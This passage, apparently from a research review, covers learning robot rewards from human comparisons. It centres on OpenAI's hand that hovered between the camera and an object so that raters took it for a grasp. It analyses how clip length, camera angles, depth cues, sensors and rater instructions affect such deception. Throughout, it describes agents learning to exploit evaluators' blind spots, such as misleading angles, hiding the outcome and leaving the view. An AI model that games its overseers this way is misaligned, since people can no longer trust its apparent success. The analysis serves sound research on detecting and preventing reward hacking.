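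Since nobody has a full list of a person's features either, Lang and Forré also propose belief models that "cover" the true one. Such a model can use different features, and more of them, as long as it can represent every combination of values and judgments that the true model allows. They suggest building one from the internal representations of large pretrained AI models. Their paper is purely theoretical, and it is an open question whether those representations would be rich enough.

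Li and colleagues object that belief models of this kind rely on hand-specified beliefs, which don't transfer to open-ended tasks. The objection is stronger for an agent that browses the web and writes code than for a robot in front of a fixed camera, where the rater is unsure about only a few things. Covering models are meant to answer the objection by avoiding exact specification, but no one has built one yet.

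Zolnouri and Cayci (2026), in *Preference-Based Reward Learning under Partial Observability with Inexact Dynamics*, study a learner that uses data to estimate its own beliefs rather than the rater's. The learner can't see the full state, so it builds a model of how hidden states change and what observations they produce. It uses this model to keep a running estimate of the current state, then uses that estimate to fit rewards to comparisons.

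Their bound on the error in the learned reward separates the effect of too few comparisons from that of a faulty model of the world. Collecting more comparisons shrinks only the first effect, so it can't make up for a faulty model. However, they assume that raters choose based on correct beliefs about the hidden state, which excludes a rater who mistakes a hovering hand for a grasping one. Their guarantee also requires the influence of past hidden states to fade quickly. This condition probably fits grasping poorly, since an object in a firm grip tends to stay there.

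Lang and colleagues prove that when there is no ambiguity, small errors in the learner's estimate of a rater's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred return. How small the errors in the estimate must be depends on how much the rater's beliefs vary between observations. In the example with the shadow, the rater was 0.7 sure of a grasp without the shadow and 0.2 sure with it. If the learner wrongly assumed 0.32 with the shadow, it would infer h = 1.10 and e = −0.22, and would still train the robot to grasp. If the shadow had lowered the rater's belief only to 0.6 and the learner assumed 0.72, the error would be the same size, but the learner would infer h = −0.8 and e = 4.2, and would train the robot to hover.

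### How much depends on the assumptions

Deterministic observations are a reasonable assumption for a simulated robot and a fixed camera. If the camera moved at random between clips, the same behaviour would produce different pictures, and the recorded choices would average over them. An average of choice probabilities generally doesn't equal the choice probability for the average return, so the proof that training learns G_obs would fail. The arithmetic about over- and underestimation would still hold for any policy that looked better but was worse, and the ambiguity result doesn't depend on the assumption.

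Randomness in what the rater sees can even help the learner. Lang and colleagues describe a rater who sees a signal of which of two actions the agent took, and the signal is correct two thirds of the time. The rater is often wrong but forms a different belief after each signal, so with enough comparisons, a learner that knows those beliefs can work out the value of each action. It couldn't do this if both actions always looked the same to the rater.

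The assumption about how raters choose is more doubtful. It requires them to calculate expected returns from their beliefs and to make errors whose frequency depends only on the gap between those returns. In the interview with Filan, Emmons agreed that this is generous, because it lets the learner deduce exactly how much people prefer one thing to another from how often they choose it. Real raters might treat a likely grasp as a certain one. In the example, that would raise the hoverer's apparent score to 0.95 and the weak grasper's to 0.20, so hovering would still score higher. The diagnosis therefore holds even if raters are fairly careless, but the remedy is less robust, because a learner that corrects for beliefs relies on the exact sizes of those gaps.

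Lang and colleagues also assume unlimited comparisons and a rater who judges complete runs. The raters in 2017 made 700 comparisons for each robot task and saw only short clips.

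## Clip length

The learning system counts a clip's length in steps rather than in the seconds a rater experiences. One second of video covered between 10 and 40 steps in the robot tasks of 2017 and about 15 in the Atari games. Later papers often give lengths only in steps, which makes it hard to compare how much their raters could see in each clip, because 20 steps could last two seconds in one simulation and half a second in another.

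If a clip opens with the hand already at the object, the rater can't tell whether the fingers closed around the object or slid in front of it. When the clip ends, the rater doesn't know whether the grip would have held for another second, or whether the robot could have lifted the object and put it down somewhere else. Raters have to guess, but the system usually has the rest of the recording and could show them more of it, which would only take more of their time.

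### The choice made in 2017

Christiano and colleagues report one experiment on clip length, in which they cut the robot clips to a single step. The agents did much worse, and the researchers concluded that matching the original results would have taken significantly more comparisons. They couldn't run the test on Atari because the reward predictor there needs several consecutive screens. They give no figures for clips longer than usual.

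A program that knew the true reward answered all 700 queries in each run, so the poor result can't be due to how little a person can tell from a still picture. A likelier explanation is that each answer covered less behaviour. With single steps, 700 comparisons cover 1,400 steps, while with clips of 15 to 60 steps they cover between 21,000 and 84,000.

Christiano and colleagues found that, with human raters, longer clips were much more useful per clip but much less useful per frame. People needed a while to work out what was going on in a short clip, so shortening it further saved little time. Beyond a certain length, rating time grew roughly in line with clip length. The researchers tried to use the shortest clips in that range.

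This is a sensible way to save raters' time, but it ignores how long it takes to see whether the agent succeeded. If people understand what they are seeing equally quickly in two tasks, the rule gives both the same clip length, even if failure is visible immediately in one and only after ten seconds in the other.

Earlier researchers had asked people to compare whole runs. With short clips, Christiano and colleagues collected about a hundred times as many comparisons as two of those earlier studies in less than ten times as many hours of human work, so each comparison took less than a tenth as long. In games where points are rare, very short clips often produce ties because neither clip contains any scoring. Using clips instead of single moments kept such ties from dominating the data.

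The clips may have been too short for people to judge in Qbert, an Atari game in which a character hops around a pyramid of blocks, changing their colours. The agent trained on human comparisons never learned to beat the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suggest that short clips of Qbert can be confusing and hard to evaluate. The agent trained on the program's answers eventually performed almost as well as one trained on the game's own score, so the clips were long enough for a judge that knew the score.

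That fits the paper's suggestion, but there was only one run with human raters, and the paper reports other problems with human feedback across the games, such as disagreement among contractors. Being confused is also different from being fooled, since confused raters give scattered answers or press "can't tell", which slows learning. The raters watching the robot hand presumably thought they understood what they saw.

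### What longer clips cost

*Recent Advances in Leveraging Human Guidance for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, a 2021 survey by Zhang, Torabi and colleagues, describes choosing the clip length as challenging. Shorter clips allow more detailed feedback, but raters have to give it more often. The survey suggests letting raters adjust the length or having the agent vary it according to how detailed the feedback needs to be. With the first option, a suspicious rater could lengthen a clip to see more of what the agent did.

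Longer clips also make it harder to work out which moment led to the preference. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) used simulated preferences between whole runs and suggests that this difficulty caused the noise in its results. Shorter segments would have reduced the problem, but the paper describes judgments of whole runs as closer to how people form preferences.

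*Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) limited clips to 200 steps when it had people rate Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The researchers found 50 steps too short to judge the behaviour properly, but expected much longer clips to be harder to learn from. They don't report training results for other lengths. Some clips were shorter than the limit because the robot had failed early, so a clip's length hinted at how well the robot had done.

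Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, put the trade-off into a formula. Their method trains a policy directly from comparisons, without a reward predictor. They assume that a rater adds up the reward in a clip and then adds a guess about how well the agent will do afterwards. The guess can be wrong by at most ν. Let L be the number of steps in a clip, N the total number of steps the rater watches, and γ the discount factor, a number slightly below 1 that reduces the weight of each later step. With probability 1 − δ, the error in the estimated value of the policy is at most

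√(L ln(2/δ) / N) / (1 − γ) + γ^(L−1) ν

The square-root term grows with L because the same amount of footage yields fewer clips to average. The ν term shrinks as L grows because each clip shows more of the future, leaving the rater less to guess. For example, suppose γ = 0.99, which makes the highest possible return 100. Suppose also that the rater's guess is off by up to 20, the total footage is 100,000 steps, and δ = 0.05.

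| Steps per clip | Error from having few clips | Error from guessing the future | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 20.0 | 20.6 |
| 20 | 2.7 | 16.5 | 19.2 |
| 200 | 8.6 | 2.7 | 11.3 |
| 1,000 | 19.2 | 0.0 | 19.2 |

The best clip length also depends on how much footage people can watch. In this example, where a lower total is better, 200-step clips total 11.3 and 400-step clips total 12.5. With ten times the footage, the 400-step clips are better, with a total of 4.2 against 5.4.

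Assmus and colleagues tested clips of 5 to 40 steps on a simulated running robot, using six different amounts of footage and averaging the results across 4,000 random seeds. The best clip length increased with the amount of footage. A program calculated all the preferences from the true reward. To account for what happened after a clip ended, it used the rest of the recorded run.

The formula doesn't cover a rater who misreads the clip, because ν applies only to what happens after the clip ends. If an empty hand seems to hold the object throughout a clip and the rater gives it one undeserved point per step, the error grows with the length of the clip. With the same discount factor, the error is about 17 points for a 20-step clip and 86 for a 200-step clip.

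### Judging the clip or where it leads

The 2017 choice formula assumes that raters compare the total reward in each clip. *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2022) shows the weakness of this assumption with two clips of a fast car near a brick wall. In the first, the car is heading for the wall, but the clip ends before the crash. In the second, the car narrowly avoids a crash and scrapes the wall. The scrape lowers the second clip's total, while the crash happens after the first clip ends, so the first clip has the higher total even though its car is about to crash.

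Knox and colleagues propose that people judge by regret instead, meaning how far the behaviour falls short of the best available. When actions have predictable results, the regret of a clip is

regret = V(start) − (reward in the clip + V(end))

where V is the highest total reward that the agent could still get from that point on. Say a scrape costs 5 and a crash costs 100. The first car starts out safe, with V = 0, and ends up where a crash is unavoidable, with V = −100. It loses nothing during the clip, so its regret is 100. The second car starts where a scrape is the best it can hope for, with V = −5. It loses 5 and ends up safe, so its regret is 0. Regret favours the second car, as most people would.

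Knox and colleagues tested whether regret or summed reward better predicts people's choices. They collected 1,812 comparisons from 50 people, who had first learned the task. The clips showed a delivery van making three moves on a grid. Regret predicted the choices better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for summed reward and 0.69 for random guessing. When the researchers fitted separate weights, the value of where the van ended up counted 0.94 times as much as the reward collected on the way, and the value of where it started counted about half as much.

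When clips are very short, people give a lot of weight to what they expect to happen next. If they judge robots the same way, they also give a hand that seems to be holding an object at the end of a clip credit for the lift they expect to follow. Under the 2017 instructions, raters were to judge only what they saw in the clip, which may have reduced this effect, but nobody measured it.

Knox and colleagues varied the length of the clips from 1 to 20 steps on 30 randomly generated versions of the delivery task. A program chose between clips by either summed reward or regret, and the learning system assumed the same rule. With summed reward, longer clips led to good policies more often. The rank correlation between length and success averaged 0.80 when the program made no errors and 0.51 when its choices were partly random. With regret, length made no significant difference when the program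 made no errors and only a minor difference when its choices were partly random.

A plausible reason is that regret includes consequences that come after the clip ends, while summed reward includes them only if the clip is long enough to show them. At 20 steps with no errors, the two rules performed about equally well. But the program could calculate regret because it had the true value of every position. A person who believes that an empty hand is holding an object would put the wrong value into the formula, and the learning system could not detect the error.

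No fixed clip length is enough for every task if raters judge clips by summed reward and never make random errors. Knox and colleagues prove this by constructing tasks that are slightly too long for the clip. For instance, suppose clips last four steps and an agent can take either a shortcut that loses 10 points at once or a detour of five steps. If each step of the detour loses 1.9 points, the detour is better, because it loses 9.5 in total. If each step loses 2.1 points, the shortcut is better, because the detour loses 10.5. But a clip can show only four steps of the detour, a loss of 7.6 or 8.4 points, so the rater prefers the detour in both cases. Random errors would help here, because the rater would choose the shortcut slightly more often in the second case, where the gap between the two clips is smaller.

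### Labels for segments and for whole runs

*Learning Quality-Controllable Robot Policies with Iterative Hindsight Relabeling* (Kang, Shin and colleagues, October 2026) reports the largest recent difference between short and long judgments. The robots learn by imitating recorded runs, each labelled by a measure of quality such as speed. The researchers then ask the robots for runs with the best label, add the new successful runs to the data and train again. One experiment compared a single label for the whole run with separate labels for short segments, each extending eight steps on either side of a given moment.

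| Type of label | Success on Square | Success on Transport |
|---|---|---|
| Whole run | 84.3% | 13.3% |
| Short segments | 48.0% | 3.7% |
| Both | 71.0% | 4.0% |

Square and Transport are simulated tasks in which robots handle objects. The gaps are wide, but each figure comes from a single training run, and the gap on Transport is 40 successes versus 11 out of 300 attempts.

Nobody watched any clips in this experiment. A formula calculated the labels from the speed of the robot's hand, and the training data included only successful runs, so the labels did not indicate whether the robot had done the task. The percentages show how often the trained robot succeeded, not how accurate the labels were.

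Kang and colleagues attribute the result to the stages of a task. A robot moves quickly when it approaches something and slowly when it inserts a part, so the speed of a short segment depends partly on what the robot is doing. They tried to correct for this by comparing segments only with others from the same tenth of a run, but this wasn't enough. A policy could still improve its score from moment to moment without getting closer to finishing the task.

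The hovering hand also looks good at every moment without ever grasping the object. But in the robot study, the labels for short periods accurately measured the wrong thing, while the people rating the hand misjudged what they saw. Measuring the robot's speed over a whole run doesn't show whether a person would have recognized a false grasp.

### Would a longer clip have exposed the hand?

Whether a longer clip would reveal that the robot hadn't grasped the object depends on what the robot had to do after grasping it. OpenAI's account mentions only grasping. If the hand can stay between the camera and the object, a minute of video looks much the same as a second. If the robot has to lift the object, the hand must rise, and the object it failed to grasp stays on the table. Once the hand has moved far enough, the camera shows the object below it, unless part of the arm still covers it.

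Lifting helps because it lets people judge movement instead of contact. *FailBench* (2026) tested 13 AI systems that watch robots and decide whether they succeeded, using 2,197 attempts from 14 public sources. The best system reached a balanced accuracy of 0.77, where guessing would give 0.5. The systems did much better when an object's movement showed whether the attempt had worked, and were close to guessing when success depended on fine details of contact. People may be better than these systems at judging contact, but they would probably also find a lift easier to judge.

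With short clips, the agent may learn to stop before the lift shows that it hasn't grasped the object. For example, a hand might hover in front of the object for three seconds and then rise without it. If each clip lasts 1.5 seconds, the rater approves of the hovering and rejects the empty hand rising. The predictor then gives a high reward to hovering and a low one to rising, so the policy learns to hover and never attempt the lift. A rater who sees all five seconds in one clip can reject the whole attempt, which also lowers the predicted reward for hovering. However, the agent could hover for the full five seconds, so the rater must also treat a hand that never rises as a failure.

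Longer clips are also more likely to show the rater the hand briefly drifting aside and spoiling the illusion, until training makes such slips rare. If the hand drifts aside for an instant halfway through a ten-second attempt, a 1.5-second clip taken from a random point has an 18% chance of including that instant, while a 4.5-second clip has an 82% chance.

If the outcome is visible at the end of an attempt, showing the last frame might work almost as well as showing the whole recording, and it would take the rater only a moment. In *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* (2026), a study of simulated robot attempts wrongly recorded as successes, one of the automatic detectors uses only the final image, measuring where the object is and how much of it is visible. The final image could show whether a robot has lifted an object, but it probably couldn't show whether a hand still covering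 the object has grasped it, since a real grasp also hides part of the object.

The closest evidence on whether seeing consequences protects raters from being fooled comes from language models. *RLHS* (2025) used a model to simulate what a person would do after receiving an AI system's answer and how that would turn out. Evaluators saw this outcome before they rated the answer. Systems trained on these ratings were significantly less misaligned than systems trained on immediate reactions. This supports showing raters what happens next, but the evaluators got new information about the outcome, which a longer clip doesn't provide if it only shows more of a hand covering an object.

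No published study appears to have varied the length of robot clips and counted how often people were fooled. The tests by Assmus and colleagues and by Knox and colleagues used programs as judges. These programs always had access to the true reward, so the tests measure how efficiently a system learns from judges that can't be fooled. The 2017 work used human judges, but it reports how much time they spent and how useful their answers were.

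A direct test of clip length would be fairly cheap because it doesn't require training an agent. Researchers could record real grasps and hovering hands with the same camera, cut the recordings to 1.5, 5 and 15 seconds, show each length to a different group of raters, and count how often each group preferred the hovering hand. Half of the recordings should include an attempt to lift the object, and half should show the hand staying still. Raters should make fewer errors with longer clips in recordings with a lift attempt. Clip length should make little difference when the hand stays still, because raters would need to see it from another angle.

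## Camera viewpoint

A camera records the direction light comes from but not how far it has travelled. In the simplest model of a camera, a point X cm to the side of the camera's axis and Z cm in front of it appears in the image at

x = f × X / Z

where f is a constant of the lens. Doubling both X and Z leaves x unchanged, so all the points on one line of sight land on the same spot. If several objects lie on that line, the nearest one hides the others.

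If a robot's hand is 12 cm wide and 60 cm from the camera, it hides a strip 12 × 100/60 = 20 cm wide at a distance of 100 cm from the camera. A ball 6 cm across, centered in that strip, is completely hidden with 7 cm to spare on each side, even though the hand is 40 cm in front of it.

A picture that shows the ball between two fingers would be more convincing. The fingers must be 6 cm apart to hold the ball. But if the fingers are 60 cm from the camera and the ball is 100 cm from it, fingers only 3.6 cm apart line up exactly with the ball's edges. A rater who knew the ball's true size might notice that it looks too small for the hand, but this is hard to notice in the few seconds a rater spends on two clips.

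The hand can drift 4.2 cm to either side and still cover the whole ball, and it can be at any distance between 60 cm and the ball. A real grasp requires much more precise placement, which helps explain why random movements would produce an overlap far more often than a grasp.

### What a second camera adds

A second camera, level with the ball and 100 cm to one side, would look across the first camera's line of sight. Depth in the first picture would become sideways distance in the second, so the 40 cm gap would look nearly seven times as wide as the ball.

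A large gap would show from a much smaller angle. Treat the hand as a cylinder 12 cm across and ignore perspective. If the gap is s cm and the second camera is θ degrees round from the first, the outlines of the hand and the ball separate when

(s + 9) × sin θ > 9

where 9 cm is half the width of the hand plus half the width of the ball. A 40 cm gap shows at about 11 degrees, a 5 cm gap at 40 degrees, and a 1 cm gap only at 64 degrees. Two cameras mounted close together would therefore have exposed a hand hovering far from the ball, but not one that stopped just short of it.

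The side camera also can't show distance along its own line of sight. A hand 40 cm from the ball along that line would seem to touch it in the side view, but the first camera would show the gap. If the hand overlaps the ball in both views, it must be beside the ball or around it, but its fingers may not be pressing on it.

Football referees have a similar problem when they judge contact between players. *A Preliminary Analysis of the Importance of Distance, Angle, and Insight*, which examined 42 penalty situations, counted a referee's angle as good if the referee could clearly see a gap between the players' bodies. Judging a grasp likewise requires a view that would show any gap.

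The rater also has to use the second view. *World Action Agent* (2026) describes an AI system that controlled a robot arm and had access to front and side views. Before closing the gripper, it judged that both fingers overlapped the sides of a pudding box, although the side view showed the box out of line with them. The gripper closed on nothing. In another failed attempt, the system described a bowl as centred on a plate when the bowl was off towards the edge.

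In the numerical example with the hoverer and the weak grasper, suppose the side view exposes every hovering hand and makes raters 95% sure of a real grasp, but they look at it in only half of the clips. The hoverer's apparent score falls from 0.665 to about 0.33, but the weak grasper's is only about 0.17, so training still favours hovering. The weak grasper scores higher only if raters check the side view in roughly three quarters of the clips.

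### OpenAI's white lines

OpenAI doesn't report using a second camera. Its researchers write that the white lines they added as depth cues "addressed this particular problem", but they give no measurement of the effect. They also don't say in the announcement how the lines related to the hand and the object, or whether the robot later learned a real grasp.

A line connecting a floating object to a surface can reveal the object's depth. Suppose the camera is 50 cm above a table and a ball rests on the table 100 cm away. A hand that covers the ball from 60 cm away, measured along the table, must be floating 20 cm above the table. In the picture, a vertical line from the hand would meet the table about 40 degrees below the horizontal, while the ball is only 27 degrees below, so a viewer can see that the hand is well in front of the ball. A shadow directly under the hand would give the same information.

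Research on people who steer robot arms by video suggests that such a repair can work. *Visual enhancements in pick-and-place tasks* compared a flat display with a stereoscopic one, which shows each eye a slightly different picture. People generally did better with the stereoscopic display, but they did equally well with the flat one when it had a suitable perspective and a grid with reference lines.

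Park (1998) found in *The effects of display format and visual enhancement cues* that the design of reference lines matters. People used a simulated arm to pick up an object and put it in a storage rack. Without added cues, they did better with several flat views than with a perspective or stereoscopic display. Four reference lines or a translucent cylinder closed the gap, but a single reference line did not.

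These experiments make OpenAI's account more plausible, but the people in them had an advantage over raters because they could move the arm and watch what happened. Raters see only clips, and these come from a policy that training pushes towards whatever looks good. The lines would also have to stay readable as the policy changed, and OpenAI doesn't report whether they did.

### Choosing between lines, views and sensors

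Lines take little of a rater's time because the number of videos stays the same. The other options show more but require more of the rater.

| Aid | What it reveals | Cost to the rater | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines or shadows | How far the hand is from the object | Learning to read them | Whether the fingers grip |
| Second fixed camera | A gap along the first camera's line of sight | Another video for each clip | Very small gaps, or a gap behind the arm |
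| Movable camera | A gap from any side that is open to view | Time to look for a good angle | The inside of a closed hand or a socket |
| Contact or joint readings | Touch, or the load on the arm | A number or signal to interpret | Touch without a firm grip |

If researchers add a second camera, a straight side view is probably better than another slanted one. *Using Two-Dimensional and Perspective Views of Terrain* (St. John, Oonk and Cowen, 2000) describes an earlier test in which people saw a ball hanging above a block made of cubes and had to pick the cube directly beneath it. People who saw flat views from the top, front and side were far faster than those who saw two slanted perspective views. The flat views also made people faster and more accurate at counting the moves from a cube to the ball.

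The perspective view was better for recognising the shape of the block, because combining flat views takes time. St. John and colleagues found the same difference between tasks in three new experiments with maps of terrain. People pictured the landscape better with perspective views, but judged which of two points was higher more accurately with a flat contour map. Judging whether a hand has reached a ball means judging their relative position, so these results favour flat views for that task. But the people in these experiments looked at still images and did not judge a robot.

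In simulation, researchers can easily move the camera by saving the state of the world at each step and rendering it again from any angle. On a real robot, the camera has to move during the recording. *Recovering the View* (2026) tests robots that carry a camera on a separate arm and reposition it when something blocks the view. To measure the benefit, the paper compares what the moving camera records with what it would have recorded if it had stayed still. The robot and the objects move the same way in both versions, so the difference comes only from the viewpoint.

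The same measure could show whether a movable camera gives raters a better view. But letting the agent being rated control that camera would be risky. If raters approve of clips that look successful, training would reward the agent for finding misleading camera angles as well as misleading hand positions.

Motion can also be fitted to a camera that stays still. In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa did this with a robot that reaches for one of two bottles and exaggerates its movement so that a person can tell early which one it is going for. Swinging to the right is clear from above but hardly noticeable from the side, so they projected the motion onto the viewer's picture and optimised it there. For the side view, this produced an upward swing. In large user studies, people found motions designed for their viewpoint significantly easier to read.

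When something hides a robot's arm from the viewer, changing the arm's path does not affect what the viewer can infer. In the mathematics of Nikolaidis and colleagues, the gradient that the optimiser uses to improve the motion is exactly zero there, so the robot exaggerates its motion only where the viewer can see it. Similarly, when real and false grasps look identical to raters, training on their approval gives an agent no reason to prefer the real one.

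In some tasks, no outside camera can see the robot succeed. *PRM-as-a-Judge* (2026) gives the example of pushing a part into a hole. The further the part goes in, the less of it the camera can see, so a score based on appearance can fall even while the robot is doing the task properly.

Sensors in the robot may help in such cases. *How Visible Are Silent Manipulation Failures?* tested this on two simulated tasks in which a pair of arms passes a cube or inserts a peg. It collected 500 attempts per task that the robot's own check had recorded as successes. Of these, 238 cube attempts and 159 peg attempts had actually failed. One detector used only joint speeds, and the other used only the final image. The table gives the share of false successes that each detector caught in a test set of 150 attempts per task.

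| Task | Joint speeds | Final image |
|---|---|---|
| Passing a cube | 97% | 99% |
| Inserting a peg | 65% | 94% |

On the peg task, the joint detector also rejected 19% of the real successes, compared with 1% for the image detector. Adding force data to the joint detector made no measurable difference.

The joint figures are probably too high for a real robot. The simulator added no sensor noise, and the speed differences that revealed the failures were about one part in a thousand. On the peg task, a scripted controller steered towards the peg's true position, so the arm's path contained information that might be missing with another controller. The study also used a single random seed. It recommends cameras or other external sensors for catching these failures, and the results support this recommendation, at least where the camera can see the object.

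A contact sensor would detect the hovering hand more directly than joint speeds, because it would show that the fingers were touching nothing. But if raters relied on it, a policy could learn to brush the object with one finger, so they would still need the video.

### What the 2017 team removed

Christiano and colleagues removed the penalty for torque, which raters can't see. This made the comparison between human feedback and the true reward fairer, because an agent trained by people would otherwise have lost points for something its raters couldn't judge. But it also means the experiments can't show whether the agents moved their joints efficiently or with great force. Using great force could wear out the motors on a real robot, though it does no damage in a simulator.

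Researchers could instead show raters the missing quantity. *FARPLS* (Lyu, Das and colleagues, 2024) reports that people comparing robot videos would consider contact force and power use, neither of which was visible, if they had the information.

The Atari games had the opposite problem, because the picture showed too much. The policy and the reward predictor both received the game's screen, which normally displays the score, so the predictor could have learned to read the score instead of which events in the game were good. Christiano and colleagues covered the score with a black background in all seven games. They also blanked out the count of enemy ships in BeamRider and the speedometer in Enduro.

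The researchers also changed how episodes ended. In the standard robot tasks, an episode stops when the robot falls over, which gives the agent information about the goal even if it never sees a reward. The researchers removed these early endings and added a penalty to the true reward instead. The agent then had to learn from people's comparisons that falling was bad.

The researchers had less control over what a clip showed, and the raters' instructions needed a special rule for a pendulum that swung out of the picture. A new task has no reward formula to check against the screen, so someone has to work out in advance which facts matter and whether the camera shows them.

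### Evidence from human raters

No published experiment seems to have tested whether raters who see several views of a robot approve fewer false successes than raters who see only one. The study by Lyu and colleagues comes closest. It began with 12 people, who compared 36 pairs of videos in an interface modelled on the one from 2017. The videos showed a robot picking up one of six cans and putting it in a bin. All 12 people preferred the front view to the other camera angles, but one of them missed a minor collision between the can and the table while watching the videos.

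The researchers then built an interface that picks out important moments and shows each from the camera that captures it best, such as an overhead camera when a can nears the table's edge. It also charts unusual measurements, chooses the order of the video pairs and gives raters feedback on their consistency. In the main experiment, 21 people used this interface and 21 used a plain one with two videos side by side. Each person judged 105 different pairs, 10 of them twice.

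With the new interface, people gave the same answer to a repeated pair 89% of the time, compared with 79% for the plain one. They also took longer, averaging 1,877 seconds instead of 1,350, or about 16 seconds per pair instead of 12. The researchers changed several things at once, so the extra camera angles may have contributed a lot or very little.

The experiment also couldn't measure how often raters were fooled, because every video showed a successful attempt. Consistent ratings aren't necessarily accurate, since a rater can fall for the same trick twice. When asked whether they might have overlooked important details, both groups answered near the middle of the scale. A button that brings up another view may not help much if raters don't know what they are missing.

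### Evidence from machine judges

Researchers have tested camera views much more thoroughly on AI systems that judge robot videos than on people, whose mistakes may be quite different. The largest recent test is RRM-Bench-1K, from *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, November 2026). It tests 27 judges, some of them general-purpose AI models and others built specifically to evaluate robots, on 1,117 videos of real robots doing 52 tasks. Up to three cameras recorded each attempt.

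Liang and colleagues rated 715 single-view videos as sufficient to judge the task, 374 as partial and 28 as insufficient, so more than a third left out something important. The videos came from the ordinary cameras of a platform for testing robots, which nobody had arranged to mislead the judges.

In the main test, a judge decides whether the robot got closer to finishing the task or further from it between one second and the next. Liang and colleagues score the answers with Macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising progress and setbacks. A perfect judge scores 1. About nine in ten changes are progress, so a judge that always answers "closer" is usually right, but its Macro-F1 is only 0.474.

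To isolate the effect of the camera, the researchers compared 347 videos with a partial or insufficient view against videos of the same attempts with a sufficient view. The poorer view lowered the scores of 24 of the 26 judges in this comparison, 15 of them by at least 0.04. The table shows a selection of these results.

| Judge | Sufficient view | Reduced view |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.618 | 0.557 |
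| RynnValue-8B | 0.570 | 0.441 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.559 | 0.491 |
| SOLE-R1-8B | 0.494 | 0.498 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.466 | 0.337 |

RynnValue-8B and GPT-6 Luna lost the most with the reduced view, 0.129 each. Two judges did slightly better with it. One was SOLE-R1-8B, and the other scored below 0.22 with either view, so its improvement means little.

None of the judges indicated that the view they needed was missing. In 22 videos, the camera showed nothing of the task. When the seven general-purpose models compared two moments from these videos, six still answered "closer" 55% to 99% of the time, depending on the model.

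This result depends partly on how the researchers asked the question. They instructed the models to choose a direction for each pair of moments, even if the evidence was ambiguous. When the same models were given the whole video and scored each moment from 0 to 100, they could repeat a score, and their scores hardly changed on these 22 videos. Liang and colleagues note that an unchanged score is the right response when the view provides no evidence, although their main test counts it as an error. The models may therefore be better at detecting missing evidence than the main result suggests. The raters in 2017 could answer "can't tell", but a rater who mistook a hovering hand for a grasp had no reason to do so.

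Extra cameras helped some judges a great deal. Five of the specialised judges have separate inputs for different cameras. Four of them gained between 0.07 and 0.10 on videos with three cameras, and the fifth gained about 0.05. All five did better with a poor main view and two other cameras than with a sufficient view alone. Part of the gain for the first four may be artificial, because the researchers had to feed them the same picture three times in the single-view test.

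When GPT-6.1 Sol compared pairs of moments, seeing three views together raised its score from 0.635 to 0.727. That was 0.048 higher than a majority vote of its answers to the three separate views, so it was combining information across views. But when the models scored whole videos, a majority vote over separate views worked better than showing them all the views at once. A specialised judge that received its views as tiles in a single image also didn't benefit from seeing them together.

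Judgments also changed with the choice of main camera. The researchers gave seven judges the same set of views with a different camera in the main position. Agreement with the original answers was 10 to 49 percentage points lower than when the researchers reran the same input. The test used only 18 sets of recordings, but agreement fell for all seven judges.

The robots in these videos had not been trained to satisfy the judges, so the benchmark measures accidental blind spots. Some made the robot look worse. In one successful attempt, the robot put the object down out of view of its wrist camera, and most judges shown that view gave it far less credit than those shown the front view. An agent trained on a judge's approval would tend to find the blind spots that make it look better, as the robot hand did.

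An experiment with people could use the same design. Raters would compare real grasps with hovering hands, seeing the front view alone, the side view alone, or both. For raters who see both, the experimenters would need to swap which view is larger, since people may also pay most attention to the larger picture.

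## Instructions to raters

Two people can give opposite answers about the same clip of a hand in front of an object if only one of them gives the robot the benefit of the doubt. Written instructions can tell raters what to do when they are unsure. OpenAI never published any for the grasping run, but Christiano and colleagues published the ones their contractors read for the eight robot tasks and the Atari games. Several of those rules deal with things the clips don't show.

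### What the contractors read

Raters had to pick the clip "in which better things happen", judging only by "events you actually witness in the clip." In the Atari version, they also had to ignore how the agent had got into its situation, so an agent earned no extra credit for having more lives left or being on a more advanced level.

The rule that raters judge only what they see in a clip suits the 2017 choice formula, which adds up the rewards for just the steps in that clip. If a rater marks a clip down for a crash she expects a second after it ends, the predictor has to assign that penalty to steps in which nothing has gone wrong yet.

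For most robot tasks, the researchers listed what to look for, and for three tasks they ranked the criteria. With Hopper, the one-legged robot, contractors first compared how far its centre moved to the right, and moving left was worse than standing still. The height of the centre mattered only if the two clips were roughly tied on distance. Several contractors sometimes labelled the same run, and without a ranking each would have weighed distance against height in their own way.

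In Reacher, a green dot on the arm should stay close to a red one. Raters were told that being near for a while and far for a while was worse than staying at an intermediate distance. If they had judged clips by average distance, a clip with the dots 0 cm apart for half the time and 10 cm apart for the other half would have tied with a clip at a steady 5 cm. The rule works more like a penalty on the squared distance, which averages 50 in the uneven clip and 25 in the steady one. One sentence of instructions therefore told raters roughly how the reward should depend on distance, as well as what the goal was.

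Contractors had to play each Atari game for five minutes before rating it, because short clips often don't make clear what a game is about. The robot instructions have no such step, though it might have helped with grasping. Someone who had steered the hand and missed the object a few times would know how much a miss can look like a grasp from that camera.

### Which rules make hiding costly

The instructions for the pendulum task come closest to the problem of the robot hand. The agent has to keep a pole balanced on a cart, and the cart can roll off the side of the screen. Christiano and colleagues told raters to expect many "can't tells" when this happened. But if one clip showed a pendulum that hadn't fallen and the other showed no pendulum, raters were to prefer the first.

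An agent that leaves the screen therefore loses to one that balances in view. If the other agent has visibly fallen over, a rater who follows the instructions will probably press "can't tell", and the system then discards the pair. Going off screen is a bad choice for an agent that can already balance, but if the agent can't balance yet, the raters' answers don't determine whether going off screen is better or worse than falling.

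The other rules are similarly uneven.

| Rule | What happens to an agent whose outcome is out of sight |
|---|---|
| Judge only events seen in the clip | It gets no credit for success and no blame for failure |
| A visible pendulum that hasn't fallen beats an unseen one | It loses to a visible success |
| Press "can't tell" if a clip is hard to evaluate | The comparison has no effect |
| A clip that might contain a frame of the agent dying is definitely bad | It loses even if the rater is unsure |
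| A clip that starts after the agent has died counts as average play | It escapes blame in that clip |

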